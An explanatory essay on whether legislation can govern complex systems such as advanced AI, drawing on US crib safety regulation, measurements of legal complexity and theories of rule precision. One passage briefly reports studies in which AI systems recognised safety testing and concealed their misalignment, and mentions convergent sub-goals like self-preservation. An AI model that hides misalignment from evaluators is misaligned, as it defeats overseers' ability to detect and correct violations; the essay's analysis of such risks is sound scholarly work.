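# Can legislation and regulation govern complex technical systems? The limits of written rules and oversight

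## What does the argument from existing law claim?

Regulation is a public authority's use of binding rules to control what people and firms do. In most modern states it starts with a statute, which the legislature passes. Legislators rarely have the time or knowledge to settle technical details, so they commonly let an agency, a body of officials who specialise in one field, issue regulations that are also binding. Many regulations rely on technical standards, which are engineering documents, often from private organisations, that specify a product's dimensions, materials and tests. Oversight means checking whether firms comply, through methods such as laboratory tests and factory inspections, and acting when they do not, for example by fining them. Courts decide what disputed words mean and whether the agency has stayed within its powers. The statutes, regulations, court decisions, agencies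 and penalties for one field make up its legal regime.

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that because legal regimes like these already govern many dangerous and complicated activities, rules can govern powerful AI systems too. The strength of this argument depends on what a legal regime does in practice. The American regime for baby cribs is a convenient example because it is small enough to follow from the statute to the courtroom.

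### The rules for a baby crib

In 1972 Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act, which created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and let it set safety standards for household goods. As Judge Katsas (2022) explains in *Finnbin, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, the Commission must analyse costs and benefits, and it may not issue a standard if a voluntary one already deals with the risk and firms are likely to follow it. In 2008 Congress created a shorter procedure for "durable infant or toddler products", such as cribs. Under this procedure, the Commission examines the voluntary standards and then issues mandatory ones, which must be substantially the same or, where that would reduce injuries further, "more stringent". Congress required it to do this for at least two product categories every six months until it had covered them all.

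The crib regulation dates from December 2010. Most of its technical requirements are in a separate standard, F1169, written by the private organisation ASTM International, which the Commission made compulsory by referring to it in the regulation. ASTM revised F1169 in 2011, 2013, 2019 and 2025. The Commission adopted the first three revisions without changes, and its *Safety Standard for Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2026) deals with the fourth. ASTM notified the Commission of the new edition on February 2, 2026. The Commission then had 90 days to reject it, and could do so only on the ground that it did not make cribs safer. Otherwise, the new edition would become binding on manufacturers on August 1, 180 days after the notice. The Commission asked for public comments and received eight, seven from students completing a class assignment and one that was off the subject. One student raised the cost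 to manufacturers, and the Commission answered that Congress had made safety the only test.

The provisions are very concrete. If a crib has mesh sides, the maker must fit a rigid barrier that rises at least 5 inches above the mattress support, so that a child cannot slip between mattress and mesh. When a tester pushes the mesh outward with 20 pounds of force, no gap wider than an inch may open between mesh and barrier. Lawyers call such a provision a rule because its content is fixed in advance. A technician can apply it with a tape measure and a force gauge. Lawyers contrast rules with legal standards, such as "unreasonable risks of injury" in the 1972 Act, which require someone to judge afterwards what was unreasonable.

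Oversight begins before a crib reaches a shop. According to the CPSC's *Full-Size Baby Cribs Business Guidance*, the manufacturer or importer must have the crib tested at an independent laboratory that the Commission accepts, and must certify that it complies. Each crib carries a label with its date of manufacture and comes with a registration form, so that the firm can reach the buyer in a recall. Firms that break the rules can be fined. Congress set the maximum fines in 2008 at $100,000 for one violation and $15 million for a related series, and the Commission revises them every five years, according to the CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). Since the 2021 adjustment, the maximums have been $120,000 and $17.15 million, according to *CPSC Compliance* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

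Manufacturers have also disputed the meaning of words in the statute. Finnbin sold cardboard boxes with a small mattress for newborns to sleep in, and the Commission's 2021 rule for infant sleep products required a stand that its boxes lacked. The firm argued that a "more stringent" standard could only tighten requirements for products that a voluntary standard already covered, and no voluntary standard covered flat boxes. Katsas disagreed, reasoning that a requirement can also become more stringent by covering more products, and that on Finnbin's reading the Commission could never have obeyed the command to cover every category. Four years later, a maker of padded infant loungers told the same court that its cushions were textiles and therefore not "durable", a word Congress had never defined. In the D.C. Circuit's *Heroes Technology (US) LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026),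 the judges consulted a dictionary, noted that families reuse the cushions for several children, and upheld the regulation. They interpreted the statute themselves, looking for its "single, best meaning", but reviewed the Commission's reasons more leniently, asking only whether it had examined the relevant data and explained its choice.

Congress has also amended the law itself. The first crib standard applied to child care centres and hotels as well as manufacturers. In 2011 Congress limited later revisions of the standard to manufacturers and importers, unless the Commission finds that wider coverage is necessary to protect health or safety.

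### The argument in premises

One product thus takes a legislature, an agency, a private committee of engineers, test laboratories and an appeals court, all of them still at work on it. Multiply this across an economy and the result is a body of rules that no single person could read. The argument from existing law starts there:

1. Societies already run on vast and changing bodies of rules.
2. These rules keep intelligent agents and dangerous technologies in order.
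3. Advanced AI systems are agents or technologies of that kind.
4. So rules can govern advanced AI systems.

Few people would dispute the opening premise. The claim that rules keep order is causal, so it needs different evidence from a count of pages. The main problem is the phrase "agents or technologies", which combines two separate bodies of experience. Law keeps dangerous products in order by acting on the people who make and sell them. It keeps people in order partly because they can understand a prohibition and have something to lose by breaking it. An AI system fits neither case exactly, because it can plan, unlike a product such as a crib, and has no obvious counterpart to a person's fear of prison.

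In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) writes that AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision, become subjects of law in practice because their actions will either comply with the law or break it. But they have no legal personality, and human lawmakers did not write existing law with such actors in mind. Kolt still thinks people can and should shape how the law develops, and he does not conclude that it is useless here. But his point means that premise 3 needs its own argument.

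### Johnston's version

Johnston (2023) argues in *A Case for AI Safety via Law* that effective legal systems are the best way to address AI safety. In his view, all intelligent agents, human or artificial, must know the law, strive to abide by it, and face effective intervention when they break it. He defines law broadly to include not only statutes, regulations and court decisions but also contracts, professional codes, homeowners' association rules and the laws of chess, provided that the rules are codified and agents have sufficient motive to comply.

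Johnston acknowledges that proposals of this type have a poor reputation, much of which he traces to Isaac Asimov. In Asimov's stories, every robot is bound by three laws. It may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Many AI researchers cite the stories as proof that laws cannot direct a machine. Johnston quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who reported a general view that no set of rules can cover every situation and that interactions between rules create loopholes.

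Johnston accepts this criticism for short, fixed lists. The first of Asimov's laws gives no guidance when a small injury would prevent a large one, and it leaves open whether a robot must guard against harm years in the future. He would drop the law of self-preservation because it might encourage engineers to build machines that put their own survival above everything else.

In place of three laws, Johnston wants a "large and dynamic set of laws" that legislatures, courts and agencies amend continually. In 2009 he had outlined a way to do this by connecting every advanced AI system to one database of legislation, orders and case law, which would be updated as the law changes. Such a system could easily process a 200-volume set of international law that would be too much for a human reader. The set would start with existing law. Johnston would add three rules from the AI researcher Oren Etzioni: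 an AI system is subject to every law that applies to its human operator, it must disclose that it is not human, and it may not keep or reveal confidential information without the source's approval. He also suggests prohibitions on breaking out of a contained environment, on hacking and on self-replication beyond narrow limits, as well as cooling-off periods for some transactions so that slower humans can keep up.

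To deal with loopholes, he divides the corpus into a core that states values, the spirit of the law, and a much larger shell of detailed provisions. Where they conflict, the core prevails. This is a sensible answer to the literal-minded robot of the stories, but someone must now decide when a detailed provision offends a general value, which is the kind of judgment the detailed provisions were meant to spare people. Such judgments can be difficult, since American courts needed two lawsuits to settle the meaning of "stringent" and "durable", even though neither word is particularly abstract.

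Two of Johnston's reasons for preferring law carry weight. The first comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2009 that a shared law to keep the peace matters more in the long run than agreement on the right values. People with incompatible beliefs do live under one legal system, and relying on law would spare designers from having to settle moral philosophy first. The second reason is that law can be inspected. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read directly. Johnston calls AI systems and human beings black boxes and law a "white box". Citizens can read a statute, object to it and have it changed.

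The contrast holds for the rulebook but not for the thing that is supposed to follow it. Anyone can look up the one-inch limit on gaps in a crib, but the laboratory still has to push on the mesh, because the text contains no information about a particular crib. Similarly, attaching a statute book to a neural network does not change what the network is.

Johnston does not explain how to make an AI system obey the law. In a footnote he places that question beyond the scope of his brief, and he only imagines that a system would check each action it considers against all the relevant laws and adjust accordingly. But a developer who could make a system do that reliably would already have solved a large part of the AI safety problem, which is to make a system's behaviour follow a specification, an advance statement of what it must and must not do. On this reading, law provides the content of the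 specification, but developers still need some other discovery to make systems follow it. The content is still useful. Johnston objects to systems that learn values by watching people, because people behave inconsistently and often badly, and he would rather have systems follow the laws people enact after deliberation.

Some researchers expect that AI systems with very different goals would converge on the same dangerous sub-goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Johnston concedes that if the strong form of this thesis is true, any framework for aligning AI will come under strain. He doubts that it is, thinks the outcome depends on design and training, and in 2023 called the empirical evidence scant. More evidence has appeared since. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, cite studies in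 which AI systems recognised that they were being tested for safety and at times concealed their misalignment. These findings fall well short of establishing the strong thesis, but they bear directly on Johnston's third requirement, because an authority can only intervene against a violation it has detected.

### Three conclusions that need different evidence

"Rules can govern AI" may mean that people can write a large rulebook about AI, that they can keep such a rulebook coherent, or that the rulebook would control AI.

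Existing law shows that people can write a large rulebook. The only other requirement is that somebody knows enough about the subject to write the rules. Crib engineers have that knowledge, and the tests in F1169 address particular ways in which infants get trapped, fall or choke. Whether anyone has equivalent knowledge about advanced AI is a question about the state of the science, which laws on other subjects cannot answer.

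Testing the rules for coherence means searching them for contradictions, gaps and dead references, and recording how quickly someone repairs them. Even the crib rules give mixed results. Mesh-sided cribs share hazards with play yards, which have their own technical standard, but the crib standard did not address many of these hazards until its 2025 edition. ASTM closed the gap by copying provisions from the play yard standard. The CPSC's *Full Size Baby Cribs*, a guidance page for manufacturers, names F1169 as the standard that the regulation incorporates, but its next sentence refers to the latest accepted version of F3118, a different document. The error is harmless because the page is guidance and the regulation is correct, but such errors are to be expected in any large text that people maintain by hand.

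Control has to be judged by outcomes, and the number of rules is weak evidence of it. Between 2010 and 2022 the Commission received reports of at least 79 infant deaths involving support cushions. The agency had existed for decades, and Congress had told it to cover every durable product for infants, but the D.C. Circuit recounts that these cushions had no standard, voluntary or compulsory, until the Commission wrote one in 2024. Years of public education about safe sleep had done little to reduce the deaths. A rule also fails to control a firm that can afford to break it. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a campaigning body, argues that the capped fines are simply a cost of doing business for a company worth billions. It quotes a 2021 letter in which Peter Feldman, now the Commission's acting chairman, worried that the caps left his own agency too weak against large online platforms.

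Good outcomes do not prove that the rules produced them. Finnbin told the court that infant mortality in Finland had fallen since the 1930s, when baby boxes first appeared there. Katsas replied that medical and educational advances could explain the decline just as well. The same objection applies to some of the evidence for premise 2. Johnston relies on the World Justice Project, an organisation that promotes the rule of law, for the finding that the rule of law goes together with economic growth, peace and better health. The rule of law may well help to cause these benefits, but rich and peaceful countries can also pay for honest courts more easily, and a correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Proving that a rule controls a system requires a comparison with similar places or products that lack the rule, and a measure of compliance that does not come from the regulated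 firm.

### Rules for developers and rules for systems

Any claim about control must also specify whom or what the rule is meant to control. Manufacturers follow the crib standard F1169, but rules for AI could conceivably be followed by the people responsible for a system or by the system itself. Kolt and colleagues distinguish legal regulation, which places requirements on the people and organisations that build, distribute and use AI systems, from legal alignment, which means designing the systems themselves to operate in accordance with law. They favour both and insist that legal alignment cannot replace regulation.

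An example from Kolt shows the difference. A founder sets several AI agents to work on a new company without supervision, and one of them writes forecasts for investors. Suppose the forecasts are fraudulent. A rule for developers might require the firm that built the agent to test it for deceptive output before release, or to compensate the investors. That rule fails if the firm hides the test results or the regulator cannot understand them. A rule for the system would prohibit the agent from misleading investors, and the developer would build it in through training or instructions. That rule fails if the training does not produce the behaviour, which can happen even if the firm is honest and the regulator is competent. A century of experience with regulated industries is relevant to the first rule, while the evidence relevant to the second comes from testing how AI systems behave.

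Present law works almost entirely through people. AI systems do not count as legal actors with duties of their own, and Kolt and colleagues find that developers do not generally design them to comply with the law, although some developers' specifications include an instruction to do so. Recent statutes in California and New York place duties on developers, but they describe some of the risks as conduct by the model itself that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a more far-reaching proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for agents that refuse illegal actions even when these would serve their users. A legislature could also combine rules for systems with duties on firms by forbidding developers to release a system unless they can show that it obeys the law. That would ban every design for which no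 convincing demonstration exists.

Johnston moves between the two without saying so. He discusses a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making paperclips converts the whole Earth into them. He answers that the system would first have to break laws on financial transactions, competition, the environment and personal injury, so the authorities would step in long before it finished. In this answer, the laws do not restrain the system, since it breaks every one of them. The Earth survives because human officials notice the early offences, trace them to their source and still have the power to stop the system.

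## How large and complex is modern law?

US federal law has two main written collections. The US Code contains the general and permanent statutes of Congress, arranged by subject into about fifty "titles", such as Banks and Banking. The Code of Federal Regulations contains the agencies' regulations, including the one for cribs. The government publishes new editions of both, so researchers can use computers to compare the text from different years.

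### Words, units and cross-references

*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) measures the volume, structure and connection of federal statutes in the United States and Germany for every year from 1994 to 2018. For volume, it counts words (strictly, chunks of text between spaces). For structure, it counts chapters, sections, subsections and smaller units, and for connection, it counts the places where one section cites another.

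American statutes grew by 51%, from 14.0 to 21.2 million words, and German statutes grew by 64%, from 4.5 to 7.4 million, although both countries already had fully developed legal systems in 1994. In the United States the number of units rose by 83% and the number of cross-references by 53%, while in Germany units rose by 34% and cross-references by 81%. Katz and colleagues infer that dividing the text into more units and adding cross-references are substitutes. Both can make the law harder to use, because a reader has to assemble a single rule from more places.

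Statutes are the smaller part of American federal law. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) added agency regulations to the count for 1998 to 2019.

| Collection | Words, 1998 | Words, 2019 | Growth in words | Growth in units | Growth in cross-references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 15.2 million | 21.4 million | 41% | 63% | 40% |
| US regulations | 43.9 million | 84.3 million | 92% | 91% | 159% |
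| German statutes | 5.0 million | 7.7 million | 54% | 27% | 67% |
| German regulations | 3.9 million | 5.4 million | 39% | 29% | 41% |

The two American collections together came to about 106 million words in 2019. One person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, could get through these federal codes in about three and a half years, though remembering them all would be harder. In that time, the text would grow by another 7 or 8 million words at the average rate since 1998.

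The figures also leave out court decisions, state law and local law, because Coupette and colleagues counted only codified federal text. They exclude technical standards that a regulation cites without reproducing, so the 84.3 million words don't include the one-inch limit on gaps in mesh-sided cribs.

Most sections receive few or no cross-references, while 2,719 other sections cite the one on public access to agency records. In 2019 about 45% of American sections neither cited another section nor were cited by one, although nearly half belonged to a single connected network. New references tend to go to sections that are already prominent, so Coupette and colleagues conclude that the law is becoming harder to navigate, but more slowly than the number of references suggests.

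### A century of the US Code

Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025), in *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code*, assembled the US Code from its first edition in 1926 up to 2023. The early editions exist only as scanned pages, and the software that turns scans into text makes many mistakes. The researchers used an AI model to correct the spelling and spacing, then reviewed samples by hand. They also checked the 1994 and 2000 editions against the official digital versions and found that they matched closely. The 1926 edition still had so many errors that they left it out of these checks and started their comparisons in 1934.

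They found steady growth over the whole period. The earlier totals from Coupette and colleagues are much lower because they exclude headings, historical notes and records of amendments, which make up on average about 54% of the words in a title. Title by title, however, the two counts are almost perfectly correlated (0.99).

Jeong and colleagues also measured how deeply units are nested, counted as the number of steps from a title down to a given unit. In a title with two chapters, one of which has three sections, the title has depth 0, each chapter has depth 1 and each section has depth 2. The average over the six units is 8/6, or about 1.3. The Code's title on the presidency had an average depth of 3.14 in 1994 and a maximum of 6. The researchers allow for paths of up to 11 steps anywhere in the Code. Between 1994 and 2023, most titles grew mainly in breadth, by adding units at existing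 levels, but titles on the economy and on society often became deeper as well.

Their last measure, Shannon entropy, comes from information theory and describes how evenly a text uses its vocabulary. If the word k makes up a share p_k of all the words in a text, the entropy in bits is

S = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

where the sum runs over all the different words. Dividing S by log₂ V, where V is the number of different words, gives a normalised value between 0 and 1.

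Suppose an eight-word text uses only the words "crib", "mesh", "gap" and "barrier". If each occurs twice, every share is 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits and the normalised value is 1. If "crib" occurs five times and the others once each, the shares are 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy falls to 0.42 + 3 × 0.375, or about 1.55 bits, and the normalised value falls to 0.77. Title 1 of the 1926 Code had 1,003 words, 295 of them distinct, and an entropy of 7.16 bits. Since log₂ 295 is about 8.20, its normalised value is 0.87.

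The normalised entropy of the whole Code has fallen over time, which Jeong and colleagues take as a sign that legal language is becoming more standardised. Length may explain part of the fall, since a longer text contains more rare words, and these raise the maximum possible entropy faster than the actual entropy. Entropy is also a poor guide to difficulty because it depends only on how often each word occurs. Moving the word "not" from one section to another could reverse the meaning of both without changing the entropy.

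### Software measures applied to statutes

Like readers of law, programmers have to understand large texts full of instructions and exceptions that other people wrote. *Law Is Code* (Li, Azar and colleagues, 2015) therefore applies four measures used for software to the US Code: conciseness, change, coupling and complexity.

Conciseness is simply length. By this measure the Code has grown in every edition since 1926, and at an increasing rate.

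Li and colleagues compared editions the way programmers compare two versions of a file, marking which passages were added and which were removed. Title 12, on banking, changed little between 1934 and 1940, but by 1970 Congress had altered much of it and added long passages at the end. The method can also show when a subject entered federal law. "Television" first appears in the 1952 edition, "privacy" in 1964 (in the title on the postal service) and "whistleblower" in 1994.

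Coupling is the degree to which parts depend on each other. Li and colleagues give the example of a section on bonuses for retired or former members of the armed forces. It cites two other sections, one with general provisions on special pay and one with a definition. A section on military officers cites the bonus section, so an amendment to the special pay provisions could affect the section on officers, two steps away. The chain of citations shows only that an effect is possible. If the section on officers mentions the bonus merely to identify a group of officers, most changes to the pay rules will not affect it.

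The article identifies the "core" of the whole Code, the largest group of sections in which a reader can get from any section to any other by following references. It then ranks the laws passed by the Congress of 2009–2011 by how many of their sections are in the core. The health care reform known as Obamacare was the longest of these laws, at 384,324 words, and had 251 sections in the core. The 2009 stimulus act had the most, with 293, though it was not among the five longest. The Omnibus Appropriations Act ran to 216,534 words but was not in the top five for core sections, because a law that mainly allocates money can be very long without affecting much other law. This ranking is the article's most useful result because it distinguishes how long a law is from how entangled it is with the rest of the Code.

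To measure complexity, Li and colleagues adapted a software metric that counts the separate paths through a program. Each "if" in a program creates a fork, so they counted eleven words and phrases that usually signal a fork in a statute, among them "if", "except", "unless" and "notwithstanding". The total has risen substantially since 1926. However, this measure may add little information beyond the word count. In software, Jay and colleagues (2009), whom Li and colleagues cite, found an almost perfectly linear relationship between the number of paths and the number of lines.

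### One sentence counted by hand

A sentence from the 1952 edition of the US Code illustrates how much these programs miss. Section 3403(c) of the tax title used 46 words to set the tax on vehicle parts and accessories. The rate was 8% for parts of any article listed in subsection (a) or (b), "other than" tires and inner tubes and "other than" radio and television sets, "except that" the rate would fall to 5% on April 1, 1954.

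To find the tax on a headlamp, a reader had to check whether subsection (a) or (b) listed the vehicle it belonged to, whether the part was a tire or inner tube, whether it was a radio or television set, and whether the date was before April 1, 1954. The sentence contains one condition on its scope, two exclusions, one date-dependent exception, and two references to other provisions.

The list of eleven terms would catch only "except", because "other than" is not on it. Jeong and colleagues searched for the word "title" followed by a number, so they would find no cross-reference here. Coupette and colleagues would also find none, because they looked for references that name a section and this sentence names only subsections. A human reader finds four decisions and two references, while the programs would count one decision and no references. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their list is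 not exhaustive, and Coupette and colleagues acknowledge that they left out many references, especially in American regulations. The studies' growth rates are more reliable than their totals, provided that drafters' habits have not changed much.

### Keeping the text in order

The history Li and colleagues recount is also evidence on whether people can keep so large a text coherent. In 1866 Congress appointed a commission to consolidate all federal statutes. Two years later the commission reported that where several statutes modified each other, it could not state their combined effect "without writing a new statute". In 1874 Congress enacted a consolidated version that replaced the older acts. Readers soon found many mistakes and omissions, and a corrected edition followed in 1878.

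When the US Code appeared in 1926, Congress provided that courts should presume it to be correct but that the original acts would prevail if the two differed. Readers later found 537 errors in the Code, 88 of them errors of substance. Since 1947 Congress has been re-enacting the Code title by title so that its text becomes the law itself, and by 2015 it had done about half. An office of the House of Representatives now maintains the Code and recommends obsolete provisions for repeal.

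Germany has gone further in removing old law. The number of its federal acts rose from about 1,550 in 1994 to over 1,800 in 2005, and the legislature then cut it back to about 1,550 by 2011. In 2006 it passed eight statutes to clear out old law, and the total number of words also fell that year. But German statutes were still more than 50% longer in 2019 than in 1998. Legislatures can evidently find and repair faults in a very large rulebook, though the American case took decades and depended on having the original acts to fall back on.

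### What drives the growth

The official headings of the US Code are too broad to show which subjects have grown. The title on public health and welfare, for instance, also includes provisions on energy and space flight. Katz and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to regroup the statutes by their cross-references, because chapters that often cite each other probably deal with the same subject. They then followed the twenty largest groups in each country over time. Social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both, and taxes, environmental protection and immigration also grew strongly. They conclude that the growth came mainly from the expansion of the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it. The conclusion is firmer for Germany, where the twenty groups account for roughly 80% of all growth, than for the United States, where they account for about half.

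Who writes the new text depends on the country. In each of the ten largest American subject groups that Coupette and colleagues identified, regulations supplied at least 80% of the growth, whereas statutes supplied that share in half of the German groups. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, illustrates the American pattern. Its text had barely changed by 2019, but references to it had increased almost tenfold, many of them from regulations.

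These findings show where the growth occurred, but not why. Katz and colleagues hypothesize that a more diverse and interconnected society produces more diverse and interconnected rules. But their data cover only the rules and do not measure how complex either society had become. They leave the question of cause to later research.

### Is the law too complex?

Li and colleagues think the growth of law wastes time and money, creates more interactions between provisions than people can manage, and defeats one purpose of written law, which is to tell citizens in advance what it requires of them. The legal scholar Richard Epstein had already called for a simpler legal system in *Simple Rules for a Complex World* (1995). Katz and colleagues are more favourable, writing that carefully designed rights, duties and institutions can enable people to engage in increasingly complex social and economic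 activities. If so, a growing body of law may be a sign that the state can deal with new demands.

Ruhl and Katz (2015) argue in *Measuring, Monitoring, and Managing Legal Complexity* that the dispute cannot be settled in these terms. Describing a law as complex requires a definition of complexity and a way to measure it, and judging it too complex also requires some idea of how complex it ought to be. They complain that scholars have mostly skipped this work, and cite Epstein's book as an example of a proposal to simplify the law without a measure of its complexity.

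Ruhl and Katz use the American tax code as their test case because almost everyone considers it too complex. In 2012 it had nearly 4 million words, Congress had changed it more than 5,000 times since 2001, and individuals and businesses spent 6.1 billion hours and $168 billion complying with it. Ruhl and Katz argue that even these figures do not prove the code is too complex. People in Greece reportedly spent little time and money complying with tax law, but that does not make Greek tax law simple. They compare the compliance burden to a patient's temperature, which shows how ill the patient is but not why. If everyone agreed to cut the burden to 2.7 billion hours, Congress would still not know which provisions to change.

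A word count cannot establish that there is too much law. But a citizen who loses days to a tax return has a legitimate complaint even if no one has calculated the ideal length of the tax code, and the burden of compliance at least reflects law's effect on people rather than the length of its text. Growth alone also cannot show whether government is gaining capacity or decaying. Agencies that wrote 40 million additional words in two decades can certainly produce rules, but those words may have solved new problems or merely patched old rules that did not work.

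To tell these apart, researchers would have to observe what people do. Coupette and colleagues study only law in books, not law in action, and Katz and colleagues list the effect of legislation on behaviour as a question for future work. They suggest combining legal texts with data on households, firms and financial markets. None of the measures so far includes such data, so a section that everyone ignores adds as many words, units and references as one that everyone obeys.

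## How exactly can a rule state what it forbids?

Legislatures and agencies often add to the law because its existing words do not settle a case that has come up. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words will always leave some cases unsettled. His example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. In the passage, reproduced on Harvard's *legal theory* page on the debate, Hart writes that words must have "a core of settled meaning" for people to communicate with them at all, and that a "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds this core.

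Hart later called this feature open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Waismann had pointed out that a word can be clear in every case so far, yet leave people unsure whether it applies to a new one. Nobody has decided, for example, what to call an animal that looks like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. Definitions do not solve the problem, because they also consist of general words. A park authority could define a vehicle as a machine for carrying people or goods, but then someone would have to decide whether a skateboard is a machine.

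In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot write rules that settle every case. They do not know all the combinations of facts that will arise, and they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. A council that bans cars to keep a park quiet has probably never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children with electric toy cars. An official who has to rule on the first toy car therefore has no council decision to look up.

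Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied with a case in which local patriots want to put a working Second World War army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet the council hardly meant to ban memorials. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller concluded the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. That conclusion is too strong, since a motorist who takes a short cut through the park has no comparable excuse. But the truck does show that a rule's words can give a clear answer that defeats its purpose, which is a separate problem from the toy car, where the words give no clear answer.

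### Rules that catch too much or too little

The truck shows that the park rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it forbids harmless conduct. A rule is under-inclusive if it allows harmful conduct, and this one is, since it doesn't forbid carrying a loud generator into the park.

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, finds both errors in a rule for airline pilots. Since 1959, American regulations have made commercial pilots retire at a fixed age, which was 60 until Congress raised it to 65 in 2007. Diver supposes that pilots should stop flying when the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. He compares three ways to write this as a rule. An agency could bar pilots from their sixtieth birthday. It could bar any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables that combine flying hours,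 age, weight, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, and bar pilots with certain combinations.

Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some unsafe ones in the air. The ban on unreasonable risk is closer to the agency's aim, but two examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables might be clear and accurate, but they would be hard to use. Diver calls these three qualities transparency (clear wording), congruence (fit with the aim) and accessibility (ease of use). Improving one usually worsens another. For example, the agency could exempt healthy pilots from the age limit. If it writes "reasonably healthy", examiners will disagree again. If it asks pilots to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, the test is clear but has little to do with flying. If it defines health fully, the rule will be as hard to use as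 the tables.

The tables would be long because each independent yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible cases. Twenty conditions give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and so do ten medical measurements each sorted into four bands. An official who spent one minute on each combination, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years to decide them all.

Drafters avoid this work by ignoring most of the conditions. A rule that bans everything meeting one of the 20 conditions settles 524,288 combinations in one sentence. The age limit works this way, treating all pilots over 60 the same whatever their eyesight or experience. Such a rule goes wrong when a condition it ignores matters. To write a short rule, someone therefore has to judge which conditions are safe to ignore, which takes knowledge of the field. That knowledge is much scarcer for advanced AI than for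 cribs.

### What precision costs

Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner treated the precision of law as a question of costs in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Diver applied their approach to agencies. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Kaplow distinguished how detailed the law is from whether officials supply the detail before people act (a rule) or afterwards (a legal standard), two questions that other writers had often confused.

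Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of pollution. An agency can list the substances banned from the water supply, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous" substances. To write the list, it has to pay for scientific studies in advance. The general prohibition is cheaper to write, but each firm must work out whether its waste is hazardous, and a court may have to work it out again.

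Suppose that a rule costs F_R to draft and c_R to apply in each case, while a legal standard costs F_S to draft and c_S to apply. With N cases, the rule is cheaper when

F_R + N c_R < F_S + N c_S,

which, if the rule is the cheaper one to apply, means that N must be greater than (F_R − F_S) / (c_S − c_R).

Suppose a rule costs $1,000,000 to draft and a legal standard costs $200,000, while each case costs $100 under the rule and $1,100 under the standard. The rule costs $800,000 more to draft but saves $1,000 per case, so the two break even at 800 cases.

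| Number of cases | Total cost with a rule | Total cost with a legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,000,500 | $205,500 |
| 800 | $1,080,000 | $1,080,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000,000 | $11,200,000 |

A "case" here is any occasion when someone has to find out what the law requires, and most cases never reach a court. Kaplow would write rules for the fluids used in dry cleaning because many small shops have to dispose of them and few could study the effects themselves. He thinks a rule may not be worth writing for a substance that hardly anyone uses.

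Courts can also turn a legal standard into a rule gradually, when a decision in one case settles the question for later ones. Kaplow points out that the court must then do the work that the drafters put off, and that people have no guidance in the meantime. Waiting makes sense mainly if it produces better information, and he doubts that it often does, because a court usually learns only about the few disputes that reach it.

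By this formula, a legal standard is the better choice for rare conduct. However, the formula leaves out the cost of mistakes, which Diver includes in his list of costs. With five cases, the legal standard in the table saves $795,000. If one of those cases could end in an accident costing $1 billion, a rule that lowered the probability of the accident by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1 million, more than the saving. So a rare harm can justify a precise rule, if someone knows which rule would reduce it.

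When a harm is new, no one may yet know which conditions a rule should set. An agency could spend ten times as much on drafting and still choose the wrong ones. A legal standard lets a court use what people have learned by the time of the trial, but the trial takes place after the accident, and the firm responsible may be unable to pay for the damage. Neither rules nor standards deal well with a harm that is rare, new and very large. For such harms, the choice between a rule and a standard matters less than who has the power to act on new information before the damage occurs.

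### Who should fill the gaps?

The legal scholar Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu built their theory of incomplete law around this question. They start from the premise that no legislature can specify every harmful action in advance, so someone else must have the power to decide the remaining cases. Legislatures make law before harmful actions occur, while courts make it afterward and only if someone brings a case. A regulator can issue new regulations in advance and can also investigate and intervene on its own initiative.

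If the law is uncertain and only courts enforce it, firms may reasonably expect to get away with harmful actions. *Law enforcement under incomplete law* calls this "deterrence failure". A regulator may prevent more harm because it does not have to wait for a victim to sue. But regulators are expensive, and they sometimes stop beneficial activities.

Pistor and Xu's argument for a regulator is strongest when the expected harm is large and officials can describe the dangerous conduct well enough to monitor it at a reasonable cost. Courts are better when cases vary widely and compensation can repair most of the damage. A legislature should therefore settle a question itself when it can foresee the main cases and they are unlikely to change soon, or when the question is mainly about whose interests should prevail.

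Congress, the courts and the Consumer Product Safety Commission have each filled gaps in the American law on infant products. But the Commission's long delay over infant support cushions shows that a body with the power to fill a gap won't necessarily use it.

Advanced AI only partly fits Pistor and Xu's criteria. The possible harm is large, which favours a regulator, but officials cannot yet describe in advance which ways of designing or training a system are dangerous. Without such a description, a regulator may stop harmless work and miss dangerous work. The theory still supports giving someone the power to act early, but it also predicts that they will make many mistakes in using it.

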